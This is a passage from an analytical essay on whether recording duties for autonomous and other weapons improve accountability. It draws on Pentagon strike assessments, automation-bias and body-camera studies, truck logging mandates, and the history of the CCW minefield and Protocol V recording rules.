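Famous incidents receive unusual attention, so files on ordinary strikes better show what normally happens to records. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018 through information requests and lawsuits. Officials write these assessments to decide whether a strike probably harmed civilians. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reports that officials judged 216 of the 1,311 cases credible.

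None of the documents recorded a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, and only one identified a possible violation of the rules of engagement. Officials recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases (at most 25). They interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

These numbers do not prove that nobody was punished, because an assessment is an early step, and a later investigation could have led to discipline that would not appear in the assessment. The low number of full investigations is more revealing. It suggests that in most cases nobody went on to ask who was responsible, even though states have a legal duty to investigate possible war crimes.

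The military often had good evidence of its own mistakes. In January 2017, an American drone struck a building in Mosul where three families were sheltering. Reviewers later reported that the footage "clearly" showed eight unarmed people, some apparently children, moving in the rubble before a second strike flattened the building. The strike team had not reported any civilians. In another Mosul strike, reviewers saw people standing near a targeted car whom nobody had mentioned in the messages before the attack. Reviewers made both findings by comparing the footage with what people had said. A full engagement record would make that comparison routine.

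Aerial video was much less reliable for counting the dead. American forces bombed the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in July 2016 and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later accepted that between seven and 24 civilians might have died. Reporters visited the hamlet, documented names and concluded that the strike had killed more than 120 civilians. The military's files attributed only 4% of cases to mistaking civilians for fighters, but this was a major factor in 17% of the incidents that reporters examined on the ground. Those cases of mistaken identity accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. The gap is large, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the reporters did not choose their sites at random.

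Officials often rejected an allegation before anyone examined the video, because they had no record of a strike at that time and place. This is reasonable if the register of strikes is complete, but if it is not, officials can reject a true allegation because the military failed to record the strike. The New York Times also reported that a secret American strike unit in Syria sometimes avoided having its attacks filmed.

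The files were extensive enough to reveal repeated mistakes and could have helped the military correct its procedures even if nobody was punished, but the military made little use of them. In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University commissioned a study of civilian deaths. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, looked for patterns across the documents, but told the newspaper that almost all his findings had been cut from the final report.

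Lewis also made an argument close to the legitimation objection. He suggested that precise weapons and an elaborate system for assessing strikes may create legal and moral room to take greater risks, so that armed forces attack in city streets where they once might have held back. He was discussing precision and procedure in general, and did not measure whether record-keeping contributed. But his account is a reminder that armed forces can keep a large archive of assessments while facing very little accountability, and that the archive can still make a campaign look carefully supervised.

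### Attacks that outsiders cannot check

Most of these cases involve the United States, partly because its courts, auditors and newspapers can force the release of some records. There is much less evidence about autonomous weapons.

A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's government had pursued retreating fighters in 2020 with armed drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a small loitering munition. The panel wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many news outlets took this as the first autonomous attack on people. But the panel did not publish a log from any munition or identify anyone killed by one acting autonomously.

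Investigators can tell from wreckage that a Kargu-2 was present and perhaps that it exploded, but not which mode it was in, because a munition steered by an operator may leave the same fragments as one that found the target itself. To determine the mode, they would need the settings from before the launch, the radio traffic, and the classifications from the last minutes of flight. The people who launched the weapon may have had some of this data, but nobody outside could make them produce it. Even the first of the three outcomes, establishing the facts, therefore could not be achieved.

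The Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026 raises the same difficulty, because whoever launched the weapon would hold any log of what it detected.

Ukraine's points scheme for drone units is the clearest case of armed forces routinely acting on engagement records. Its scale suggests that armed forces can review such records in large numbers.

But the scheme rewards successes that crews choose to submit, and its analysts judge whether a strike worked, which is much easier than judging whether the crew took enough care. Ukraine could make it more useful for accountability by having analysts review a random sample of missions, including those where nobody claimed points.

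Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) pointed to reports linking American military AI in Iran and Israeli military AI in Gaza to serious harm to civilians. The Military Times investigation suggested that an out-of-date entry in a targeting platform caused the strike on the school in Minab, Iran. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have approved, so a recorder on the missile could confirm that it hit the intended building without recording anything about the mistake.

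To find the person or office responsible, investigators would need to know who had classified the site as a military compound, when anyone had last checked that database entry, whether the software flagged the entry's age, and what the approving officer saw. A recording duty limited to weapons that select their own targets would not cover any of this. States could cover it by requiring the same records for software that recommends targets.

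### What evidence would settle the question

These incidents became well known because many people died, officials changed their story or journalists pursued them, so they are not a random sample. A different selection would have included some that led to sanctions. For example, US Central Command disciplined 16 service members after an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, although none of them faced criminal charges. A single case cannot establish whether the punishments would have been lighter without recordings.

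Researchers could compare incidents that left good records with similar ones that did not, but they would need many of them. If armed forces sanctioned somebody in 2% of incidents without good records and 6% of incidents with them, a study would need about 375 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the files on the 216 credible American cases had captured every punishment and the cases were representative, zero sanctions among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.4%.

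The groups would also have to be comparable. Units that lose their logs to jamming are probably in heavier fighting than units that keep them, which may lead them to make more mistakes. If an armed force introduced recorders to its units gradually, in random order, researchers could attribute later differences to the recorders with more confidence. Something close to this comparison happened by accident in 1991, when Israeli commanders of Patriot batteries used recorders and American commanders did not, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

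Counting sanctions is not enough, because sometimes nobody deserves one. A better test would be to have lawyers outside the chain of command review the complete files on a random sample of strikes, without knowing what the military had decided. If they often recommended discipline where the military had taken none, the obstacle would be the institution that judges the records. If they mostly agreed with the military, supporters of recording would have to accept that good records often reveal honest mistakes, for which the right response is to change the system or compensate the victims.

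Autonomous weapons might produce a different mix of outcomes because fewer people make decisions after launch, so a log would contain more about the software and less about anyone's conduct. The closest parallel is Dhahran, where the failure lay in the machine's calculations and the data led to a software correction. Investigators looking for individual responsibility would have to concentrate on questions about the period before launch, such as who approved the weapon, who knew about its faults and who sent it to that place.

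Any such study would also need information about punishments that armed forces keep confidential. The letter of censure after the Vincennes incident was meant to be private, so a researcher who counted only published sanctions would have missed it even if it had stood.

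## Whether people decide more carefully when they are recorded

Armed forces rarely punished anyone over the incidents in the previous section, but supporters of recording also expect it to make people take more care before an attack. An operator who may have to answer for a strike has a reason to check the target more carefully. If they are right, a recorder would improve human control as well as document it, and the legitimation objection would be much weaker.

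The most useful evidence, from flight simulators, police patrols and trucks, suggests that people can become more careful when they expect to justify their decisions to someone, but that a recorder by itself often changes little.

### Automation bias

Supporters mainly hope that recording will reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, or despite evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this bias erodes people's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. It leads to omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction that other information contradicts. The operator in the invented strike would have made a commission error if the picture showed a lorry carrying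 pipes but they let the munition dive because the software had scored the lorry as a rocket launcher.

Both errors are common in the laboratory. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

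The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (about 89, against 84), so removing it would not have been a good solution.

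Future army officers did better in a recent experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds per aircraft. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries who did the same task in 2022.

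In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates seem low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice rounds.

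Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but their experiment cannot prove it. They varied whether the adviser was human, how thoroughly it had supposedly been tested, and whether it was right. Because they did not also vary whether anyone would log or review the answers, the study cannot show whether recording would have made the cadets more careful. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that information about the software matters.

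In civilian research, *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated drone that had to avoid collisions. The experiment examined how the types of mistakes an automated aid makes affect people's trust in it. This is also a different question from whether recording makes people more careful.

### What happens when people must justify their decisions

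Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability directly in a 2000 study. Students again flew simulated flights with an imperfect aid, and some expected to justify their performance afterwards. Different groups had to answer for overall performance, accuracy, speed of response, or how well they followed the moving target. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors than those who were not accountable. Accountability for speed or for following the target did not bring the same benefit.

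This is good evidence that accountability can reduce automation bias, at least briefly and among students. It also suggests that a recording duty could fail if reviewers check for the wrong thing. If commanders use the logs to find slow decisions, operators have no more reason to examine the target than before, and may have less.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), used a task closer to targeting. In it, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

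The results for professional pilots were less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots a similar test in a simulated modern cockpit, and making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Imposed accountability may add little for people who already work with flight recorders and face an inquiry after any accident. Soldiers probably resemble these pilots more than they resemble students, because they already answer to a chain of command.

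In most of these experiments, a researcher was present as an authority figure, whereas an operator's superior may be far away. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no supervisor in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins called the results inconclusive and noted that nobody knows how long such effects last.

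Wilkins also cites a review of psychology research, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know who the audience will be. Soldiers usually know their audience, so an operator whose commander wants more confirmed strikes can prepare a record that will please that commander.

Accountability could make automation bias worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers who must answer to others may rely more on an algorithm because they expect those people to value its objectivity. This is a hypothesis about business decisions, but an operator could reason the same way. An operator who accepts a score of 0.93 and hits a lorry can use the log as an excuse, while one who aborts when the vehicle was a launcher is on record as having overruled a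 correct recommendation. Reviewers would have to examine accepted recommendations as closely as rejected ones to avoid rewarding deference.

### Police body cameras

Police cameras are a larger test of recording, and their early results were promising. Ariel's *The effect of police body worn cameras on use* reports a trial in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, that began in February 2012. Over a year, researchers randomly assigned 489 shifts on which the department's 54 frontline officers wore cameras and 499 on which they did not. Officers used force eight times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without.

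If cameras made no difference, only 25 incidents would split at least this unevenly between two equal groups about 11% of the time. Ariel estimated that force was about twice as common without cameras, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78 times, which includes no difference.

During the camera trial, the Rialto police department as a whole recorded roughly 60% fewer uses of force than in each of the three previous years, and complaints fell from 24 to three. Ariel thinks officers carried better habits from shifts with cameras to shifts without them. This is plausible because the same officers worked both, but the trial had no comparison city, so other changes in Rialto could have contributed.

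A much larger trial in Washington, DC, avoided part of this problem by assigning cameras to officers instead of shifts. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock compared 1,189 officers who received cameras with 1,035 who did not, for at least seven months. The main analysis covered the 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts. The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer to 245 more. The researchers found no significant effect on complaints either.

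Reviews of many trials have found results closer to those in Washington than to those in Rialto. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies and estimated that cameras reduced force by 6.8%, but the confidence interval ran from a 19.5% reduction to a 7.9% increase. Complaints fell by 16.6%, but it is unclear whether officers behaved better or people complained less about the same behaviour. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, summarises an analysis of ten trials with 2,122 officers, which found no significant effect on force and a 14% higher rate of assaults on officers when cameras were present.

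In *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025) combined 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Across all the reforms, police use of force fell by an estimated 11%, which was not statistically significant. The two studies with voluntary participation found a significant reduction of about 31% in force and complaints, which they attribute partly to officers' motivation. This evidence is limited because it comes from only two studies, and the estimate did not differ significantly from those for the other studies. But as with the pilots, the people who did better may have been the ones who already wanted to.

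### Why the Rialto result did not generalise

The simplest explanation is that Rialto's 25 incidents were too few to give a reliable estimate. Jefferys and colleagues mention two others: police departments that adopted cameras early may have differed from those that adopted them later, and officers in some places could choose when to record. Officers who can leave the camera off have less reason to fear being recorded.

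Rules on when officers must turn cameras on may therefore matter. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more when departments tightly restrict officers' discretion, but they say more research is needed. Michael Cain reports in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* (2026) that, after a television investigation into excessive force, police in New South Wales, Australia, committed to mandatory recording whenever officers use force or a police power.

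But strict activation cannot be enough on its own. Washington's officers had to start recording as soon as they received a call, and Yokum and colleagues found that they generally did: officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, while those without uploaded 14. The researchers suggest that the cameras had no effect because officers may have stopped noticing them, or because mobile phones and street cameras already recorded so much that another camera made no difference. But they found no effect at night either, when fewer other cameras would have been recording. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so the cameras might also have influenced officers without them, but force and complaints did not change in either group after the cameras arrived.

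Rules on reviewing footage could help explain the difference. Rialto's officers routinely watched their own recordings, and the researchers had full access to them. In Washington, the officers with cameras produced nearly 800,000 videos a year, so officers could reasonably expect that nobody would watch most of them. This explanation is speculative because neither trial compared different review rules, but researchers could test it by randomly assigning officers to different levels of review.

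Making people more aware of a camera can also backfire. *Behind the yellow sticker* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which officers whose cameras had bright warning stickers used force more often than officers with ordinary cameras. *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Officers with stickers had more opportunities to treat people in ways that would seem fair to them, but did not take them. This result probably matters little for weapons, because the people a drone attacks cannot see a recorder on the operator's console. The recorder would also lack any calming effect that police cameras have on the public.

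An event recorder could solve the activation problem by starting automatically at launch, without a switch for the operator. The Washington trial suggests that operators still might not decide more carefully.

### Electronic logs in trucks

Recording clearly changed how American truck drivers behaved, but mostly in the behaviour that was recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) explains that drivers could drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and then had to take at least ten hours off. From December 2017, most long-distance trucks had to carry a device that logs driving time automatically and is harder to falsify than paper logs. The government expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally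 mandated truck monitoring devices*.

In *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019), Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller summarised their study of millions of inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The most serious violations of the driving-hours rule fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began, and by more than 50% once inspectors enforced it strictly. The devices were the same in both periods, so the further improvement probably came from enforcement.

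Accidents did not fall. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, they rose 11.6% among drivers who owned their own trucks and 9% among companies with two to 20 trucks. Unsafe driving also increased, especially among small and medium-sized companies that had not used the devices before. Many large companies already had them, so the researchers could use those companies as a comparison group.

The national accident totals are less striking. The Truckers Report's *Whoops ELD mandate actually increases accidents unsafe driving behavior says report*, which covers an early version of the study, gives an average of 1,717 accidents a week before the mandate, 1,912 during the first months of light enforcement and 1,703 under full enforcement. The light enforcement period fell mostly in winter, so bad weather may explain part of the temporary rise. Even so, the totals show no sign of the large safety benefit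 the government had expected.

According to the researchers, drivers want to cover as many miles as possible because their pay depends on it. Once they could no longer hide extra hours, some drove faster. Scott told FreightWaves, in *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, that the mandate had reduced productivity, so drivers "had to try to work faster".

Military operators could respond to the minimum decision time in a similar way. If commanders still expect the same number of strikes, operators might leave the target image open while they deal with another munition, or spend less time studying the area before launch. The logs would show full compliance, but the operators might know less about what they were attacking. Reviewers could make these workarounds harder by asking operators what they had checked and why, which a timer cannot measure.

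### How far the findings apply to soldiers

None of these groups closely matches soldiers who supervise autonomous weapons.

| People studied | Similarity to weapon operators | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Students in simulators | They compare a machine's advice with other information | They have little training, and nobody can get hurt |
| Professional pilots | They are trained to rely on automation and to supervise it | They are not choosing whom to attack |
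| West Point cadets | They have seconds to judge an AI's advice about a target | Nobody tested the effect of recording on them |
| Police officers | They use force under stress, with real consequences | They decide without an AI recommendation, and the public can see the camera |
| Truck drivers | They work under pressure to produce more | Their log checks a fixed limit instead of a judgement |

The student experiments support the claim that accountability can make people check a machine's advice. The pilot and police studies are better evidence of how trained people behave when they are recorded, and their results are weaker. Recording alone would probably have a small effect on soldiers. The effect might be larger if they knew that someone would question them about their decisions.

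Time pressure probably reduces the effect further, so recording is likely to help least in hurried attacks, which are what critics worry about most. Accountability can encourage an operator to compare the target with a second picture, but only if he has one and has time to look at it. The operator supervising ten munitions in the earlier example already faced overlapping decisions for more than a quarter of the targets, and a recorder would not give him more time. He might abort when unsure, which would protect civilians but could also mean missing real targets.

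The chance of review also matters, and an audit large enough to expose violations may be too small to influence individual operators. If inspectors drew the 45 records in the earlier audit example from all of Ukraine's drone strikes in 2025, each strike would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being selected. To give an operator with 200 strikes a year an even chance of at least one review, inspectors would need about 2,800 records. That is still a small share of all strikes, but each review would have to be thorough enough for operators to care.

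### An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers could test the claim with serving drone operators or air defence crews in a realistic simulator. An AI system would recommend targets and sometimes make mistakes that the operators could detect from a second source. The researchers would randomly assign the operators to three groups:

- The first group would believe that nobody could trace decisions back to them.
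- The second would know that the console kept a full record, but would expect nobody to examine it unless something went wrong.
- The third would have the same recorder, and would know that a lawyer from outside their unit would question them about a random tenth of their decisions.

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of recording, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of expected review. The second comparison may matter more in practice, because armed forces already record many remote attacks. Each operator should stay in one group throughout, to avoid the spillover that complicated the Rialto trial.

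The researchers should also vary the time operators have to decide, for example between ten seconds and a minute, and continue for several weeks to see whether the effect fades. They would need to count correct recommendations that operators rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted, because otherwise a group that distrusted everything would look careful. The researchers could also track whether operators opened the second source, which would help distinguish checking from hesitation.

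Such an experiment would be feasible. Operators whose decisions were not reviewed might accept 8% of wrong recommendations, close to the estimate for the cadets. If review halved that rate, each group would need about 550 wrong recommendations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes independent decisions, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so twice as many would be safer. About 110 operators in each group, each facing ten wrong recommendations, would provide that number. A simulator could not reproduce the fear and fatigue of combat, so a positive result would still need confirmation in the field.

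### When nobody decides on the target

Recording cannot make an operator more careful if no operator takes part in the engagement decision, as when a munition loses its radio link and selects a vehicle by itself. For these attacks, recording could only make the people who acted earlier more careful: the engineers who tested the software, the officials who approved it, and the commander who set the area, duration and type of target.

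Those people usually have more time than an operator with a 20-second window. A captain who expects questions about an order might read the test report on lorries with long loads, choose a smaller area or shorten the mission. Accountability seems most likely to help with such decisions, because the captain can still seek more information and act on it.

But the connection between a decision and its result is weaker at this stage. One approved target library may affect thousands of engagements, and years may pass before it causes a death. The engineers may have changed jobs by then, and each person can point to someone else who approved the weapon. The experiments on accountability mostly tested individuals who expected to justify recent decisions, so they offer little guidance on whether the effect would persist despite such delays and shared responsibility. Researchers could adapt the proposed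 experiment by asking officers to set a weapon's limits instead of approving its targets. They would tell some of the officers that a reviewer would compare their orders with the test reports they had received.

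## Whether earlier recording rules entrenched the weapons they covered

The legitimation objection rests partly on a prediction that regulating how a weapon is used makes a ban less likely. Recording alone probably does little to make soldiers more careful, so a recording duty would not be worth adopting if it also delayed stronger rules. The CCW's history offers some evidence about this prediction. In 1980 its members agreed on a duty to record minefields, and in 2003 they extended recording to most other explosive weapons. States later banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but negotiated both bans outside the CCW, which works by consensus.

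### The duty to record minefields

A landmine resembles an autonomous weapon in that a person decides where to lay it, but nobody chooses the victim. It stays dangerous for years, so a map of the minefield can save lives long after the fighting ends.

The original Protocol II of 1980 required parties to record the location of all "pre-planned" minefields, but only to "endeavour" to ensure a record of others. A retreating unit that laid mines in a hurry could therefore comply without producing a record, as long as it had tried to make one.

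States amended the protocol in May 1996. The new text, reprinted in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), requires records of all minefields, planned or not. A record must locate the minefield relative to at least two reference points and give its perimeter, the number and type of mines, their fuses, and the date and time of laying. "Whenever feasible", it must also show where each mine lies, although for mines laid in rows the row's position is enough.

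The parties must use these records to protect civilians once active hostilities end. A party must give the records for areas it no longer controls to the other side and to the UN secretary-general. It may withhold them for security reasons while either side's troops are in the other's territory.

The amendment also banned anti-personnel mines that common detectors cannot find. Outside fenced and guarded areas, armies could generally lay only mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. If an army scattered 1,000 such mines, no more than 100 could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one could still work after 120 days. States could postpone some of these requirements for older mines by up to nine years.

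Campaigners wanted to ban all anti-personnel mines, and complained that setting technical standards for mines meant accepting them. Their complaint had some basis, because manufacturers could build mines that met the standards, and rich armies could replace their old mines with compliant ones instead of giving them up.

Evidence on compliance with the recording rules is thin. Parties to the amended protocol report annually on matters such as training, clearance and legislation, but they do not submit their minefield records, so the reports cannot show what share of minefields armies recorded. The ICRC's *Identifying and Addressing Challenges to Implementation of Article 4 of Protocol V* (2013), which summarizes a meeting of military and mine-clearance experts, describes some individual cases. An American officer told the meeting that coalition forces in Iraq had logged more than 5,000 hazardous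 areas, including minefields, by the end of the ground campaign in 2003. In Libya, by contrast, members of Gaddafi's defeated army might be dead or in hiding, and the new government might have little information about the explosives they had used.

An accurate record can also go out of date. During the Vietnam War, Australian forces recorded where they had laid a barrier minefield, but the enemy dug up many of the mines and used them against the Australians.

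### From the amendment to the Mine Ban Treaty

In October 1996, five months after the amendment set detailed rules for using mines, Canada invited governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. On 3 and 4 December 1997, only 19 months after the amendment, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

This speed is hard to reconcile with the idea that such rules block a ban. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began only in 1992, so there was no large campaign for the 1980 rules to delay during most of the 16 years in which they had arguably protected the weapon.

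The 1996 amendment may have unintentionally helped to bring about the ban. Governments that wanted stricter rules had just seen how little they could get by consensus, which made it easier to justify leaving the forum. But Belgium had passed a national ban in 1995, so the movement for a ban was under way before the amendment and might have succeeded without it. Minefield records were also useful under the ban, because its members must clear their mined areas and report what they know about them.

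The United States, Russia, China and India accepted the amended protocol but never joined the ban. The rules on use may have given them a respectable alternative. But they also had military reasons to refuse a ban, and might have refused one even without those rules.

Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia submitted their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that the governments cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine is trying to suspend the treaty during the war, a step that Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes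 as unlawful.

The recording rules did not cause these exits. The five countries had belonged to the ban for years and left when they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never joined. Whether mines will help them is disputed. The ICRC's *Measured in decades* (2026) points out that coalition forces breached extensive minefields around Baghdad within hours in 2003, but the mines kept killing and injuring civilians for years afterwards.

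The five countries remain parties to the amended protocol, so they still have to record any mines they lay. Supporters of regulation can argue that the older rules now protect civilians where the ban no longer does. A critic can reply that the rules make it easier to leave the ban, because a government can promise to lay its mines responsibly. Both may be right, and the people who later clear those minefields will need the maps. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

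### How a qualifier weakened Protocol V

Explosive remnants of war are shells, bombs, grenades and other munitions that failed to explode or that an army left behind. Protocol V, which CCW members adopted in November 2003, deals with clearing them. Article 4 requires parties to record and retain information on the explosive ordnance they use or abandon "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After active hostilities end, they must pass this information to whoever controls the area, again "as far as practicable" and subject to their "legitimate security interests".

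A technical annex lists what to record: the areas targeted, the approximate number and type of munitions, and the general location of known and probable unexploded munitions. States apply the annex "on a voluntary basis", according to the copy of the text from IHRDA, an African human rights institute.

The table compares this duty with the rules on mines.

| Weapon | Wording of the duty | Legal position of an army without a record |
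|---|---|---|
| Pre-planned minefields, 1980 | "shall record" | It broke the rule |
| Other minefields, 1980 | "shall endeavour to ensure" | It broke the rule only if it did not try |
| All minefields, 1996 | Parties must record them as the annex specifies | It broke the rule |
| Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, 1996 | Use prohibited "unless they are recorded" | It used the mines unlawfully |
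| Other explosive ordnance, 2003 | "as far as practicable" | It broke the rule only if a record was practicable |

One of Protocol V's negotiators told the ICRC's meeting that delegates had expected Article 4 to help clearance more than any other provision. By 2012, however, an official review had found "a low level of implementation". According to the United Nations (2012), 30 parties gave positive answers about Article 4 that year, but only ten reported having set up a database of the munitions they used. The protocol then had 78 parties.

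Much of the trouble came from the wording of Article 4. France had decided not to record infantry units' use of explosive weapons, because soldiers cannot be expected to write down details under fire. If troops could record nothing else, they were to note at least the area where they had fought. Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot, who presented the French policy at the meeting, considered it consistent with the article's qualifier. Most of the other experts thought the qualifier allowed an army to record less detail about small weapons, but that excluding every infantry weapon was incompatible with the article.

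Records that cover only artillery could leave out most of the unexploded munitions. Suppose a battalion fires 1,000 artillery shells and 4,000 small grenades, and 5% of each fail to explode. That leaves 50 shells and 200 grenades, so the records would help clearance teams find only a fifth of the dangerous objects.

If a recording duty for autonomous weapons applied only "where feasible", governments could read the phrase as exempting all loitering munitions or as excusing only the loss of some flight data. Unless the text included a test for feasibility, a government could claim to comply under either reading.

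Other parties were unsure when the duty began. One expert insisted that a state needed no recording procedures until it was at war, but most disagreed. If an army began designing its forms only after the first battle, it would lose the records of that battle.

Some armies nevertheless kept good records. In 2011, Ireland introduced an electronic form across its defence forces for weapons ranging from field artillery to grenades, and required units to use it in exercises so that it became routine. Colonel Jim Burke, who described the system, said such records are also valuable when an army has to investigate hitting the wrong target or its own troops. Records intended for clearance could therefore also support accountability.

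Before Britain joined Protocol V in November 2024, it already required its forces to keep targeting records for seven years. During the Libyan campaign of 2011, those records showed that a Storm Shadow cruise missile had not reached its target, and British officials immediately told the clearance agencies. Britain's example suggests that a military's own habits may matter more than a weakly worded treaty duty, and it makes it harder to credit the treaty with the good records its members keep.

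Later reports look better but are hard to interpret. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Protocol V National Annual Reports Analysis* (2023) found that most of the parties that reported said they had procedures under Article 4. Some of them described databases of unexploded munitions on their own territory, which is different from recording what their forces fire in a war. The United Nations' *Report on the 2025 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) states that only 59 of 99 parties had sent a report for 2024 by the following September, and that 24 had never sent one. No body has the staff and mandate to check the reports, which do not have to include any strike data.

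Madiot suggested that states consider making automatic recorders mandatory on every new weapon. Artillery computers already recorded much of the necessary information, and he expected smaller weapons to do so eventually. If he was right, a qualifier such as "as far as practicable" should excuse less as technology improves. But unless someone updates the standard, armies could keep citing the limits of their oldest equipment.

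### Cluster munitions and the protocol that failed

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over an area, and some often fail to explode. Protocol V applied to these remnants but did not restrict the weapon. Between 2004 and 2006, the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group, pressed CCW members to address the weapon directly, with minimal progress. Israel's extensive use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 then prompted diplomatic action, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *How is the CCM related the negotiations for a protocol*. Norway began separate talks, which led to a ban in 2008.

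The prediction has some support here. Protocol V gave governments a recent agreement to point to, and for three years they did little about cluster munitions. Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* recounts that the United States did not favour negotiating a CCW instrument on them until 2007, when it reversed its position in response to Norway's initiative. But this does not prove that Protocol V caused the delay, because governments that valued the weapon had a reason to stall anyway. Even if the protocol did delay a ban, states agreed on one less than five years after adopting the protocol.

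The CCW talks that began in 2007 produced a draft weaker than the ban already in place. In 2010, their chair proposed prohibiting certain cluster munitions made before 1980, which would have left newer ones in use. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) reports that on 25 November 2011 more than 50 states said there was no consensus for the draft, and it failed.

The opponents made an argument much like the legitimation objection. Elton (2011), a member of the British parliament, warned in *Lord Elton addresses cluster bomb talks on behalf of CMC* that the draft would "legitimise" any cluster munition produced since the early 1980s for as long as efforts to do better kept failing. He was criticising a clause that obliged states only to "endeavour" to do better, and he compared fine words in the text to paint hiding a ship's rust. Kimball, in *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus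 on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*, also thought the draft would have legitimised continued use and undermined the ban. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) called it an attempt to give the weapon "legal cover".

Supporters of the draft also had a serious case, because most large producers had not joined the ban and a weaker rule might have removed some of their worst munitions. Mehta (2011), in *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta, Permanent Representative of India to the CD*, regretted the draft's failure. The Heritage Foundation's *U.N. Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2011) objected that the ban covered newer, more accurate and reliable cluster munitions. Article 36's *We are all Costa Ricans today*, a campaigner's account of the victory, accepts that some supporters of the draft genuinely believed it would prevent harm.

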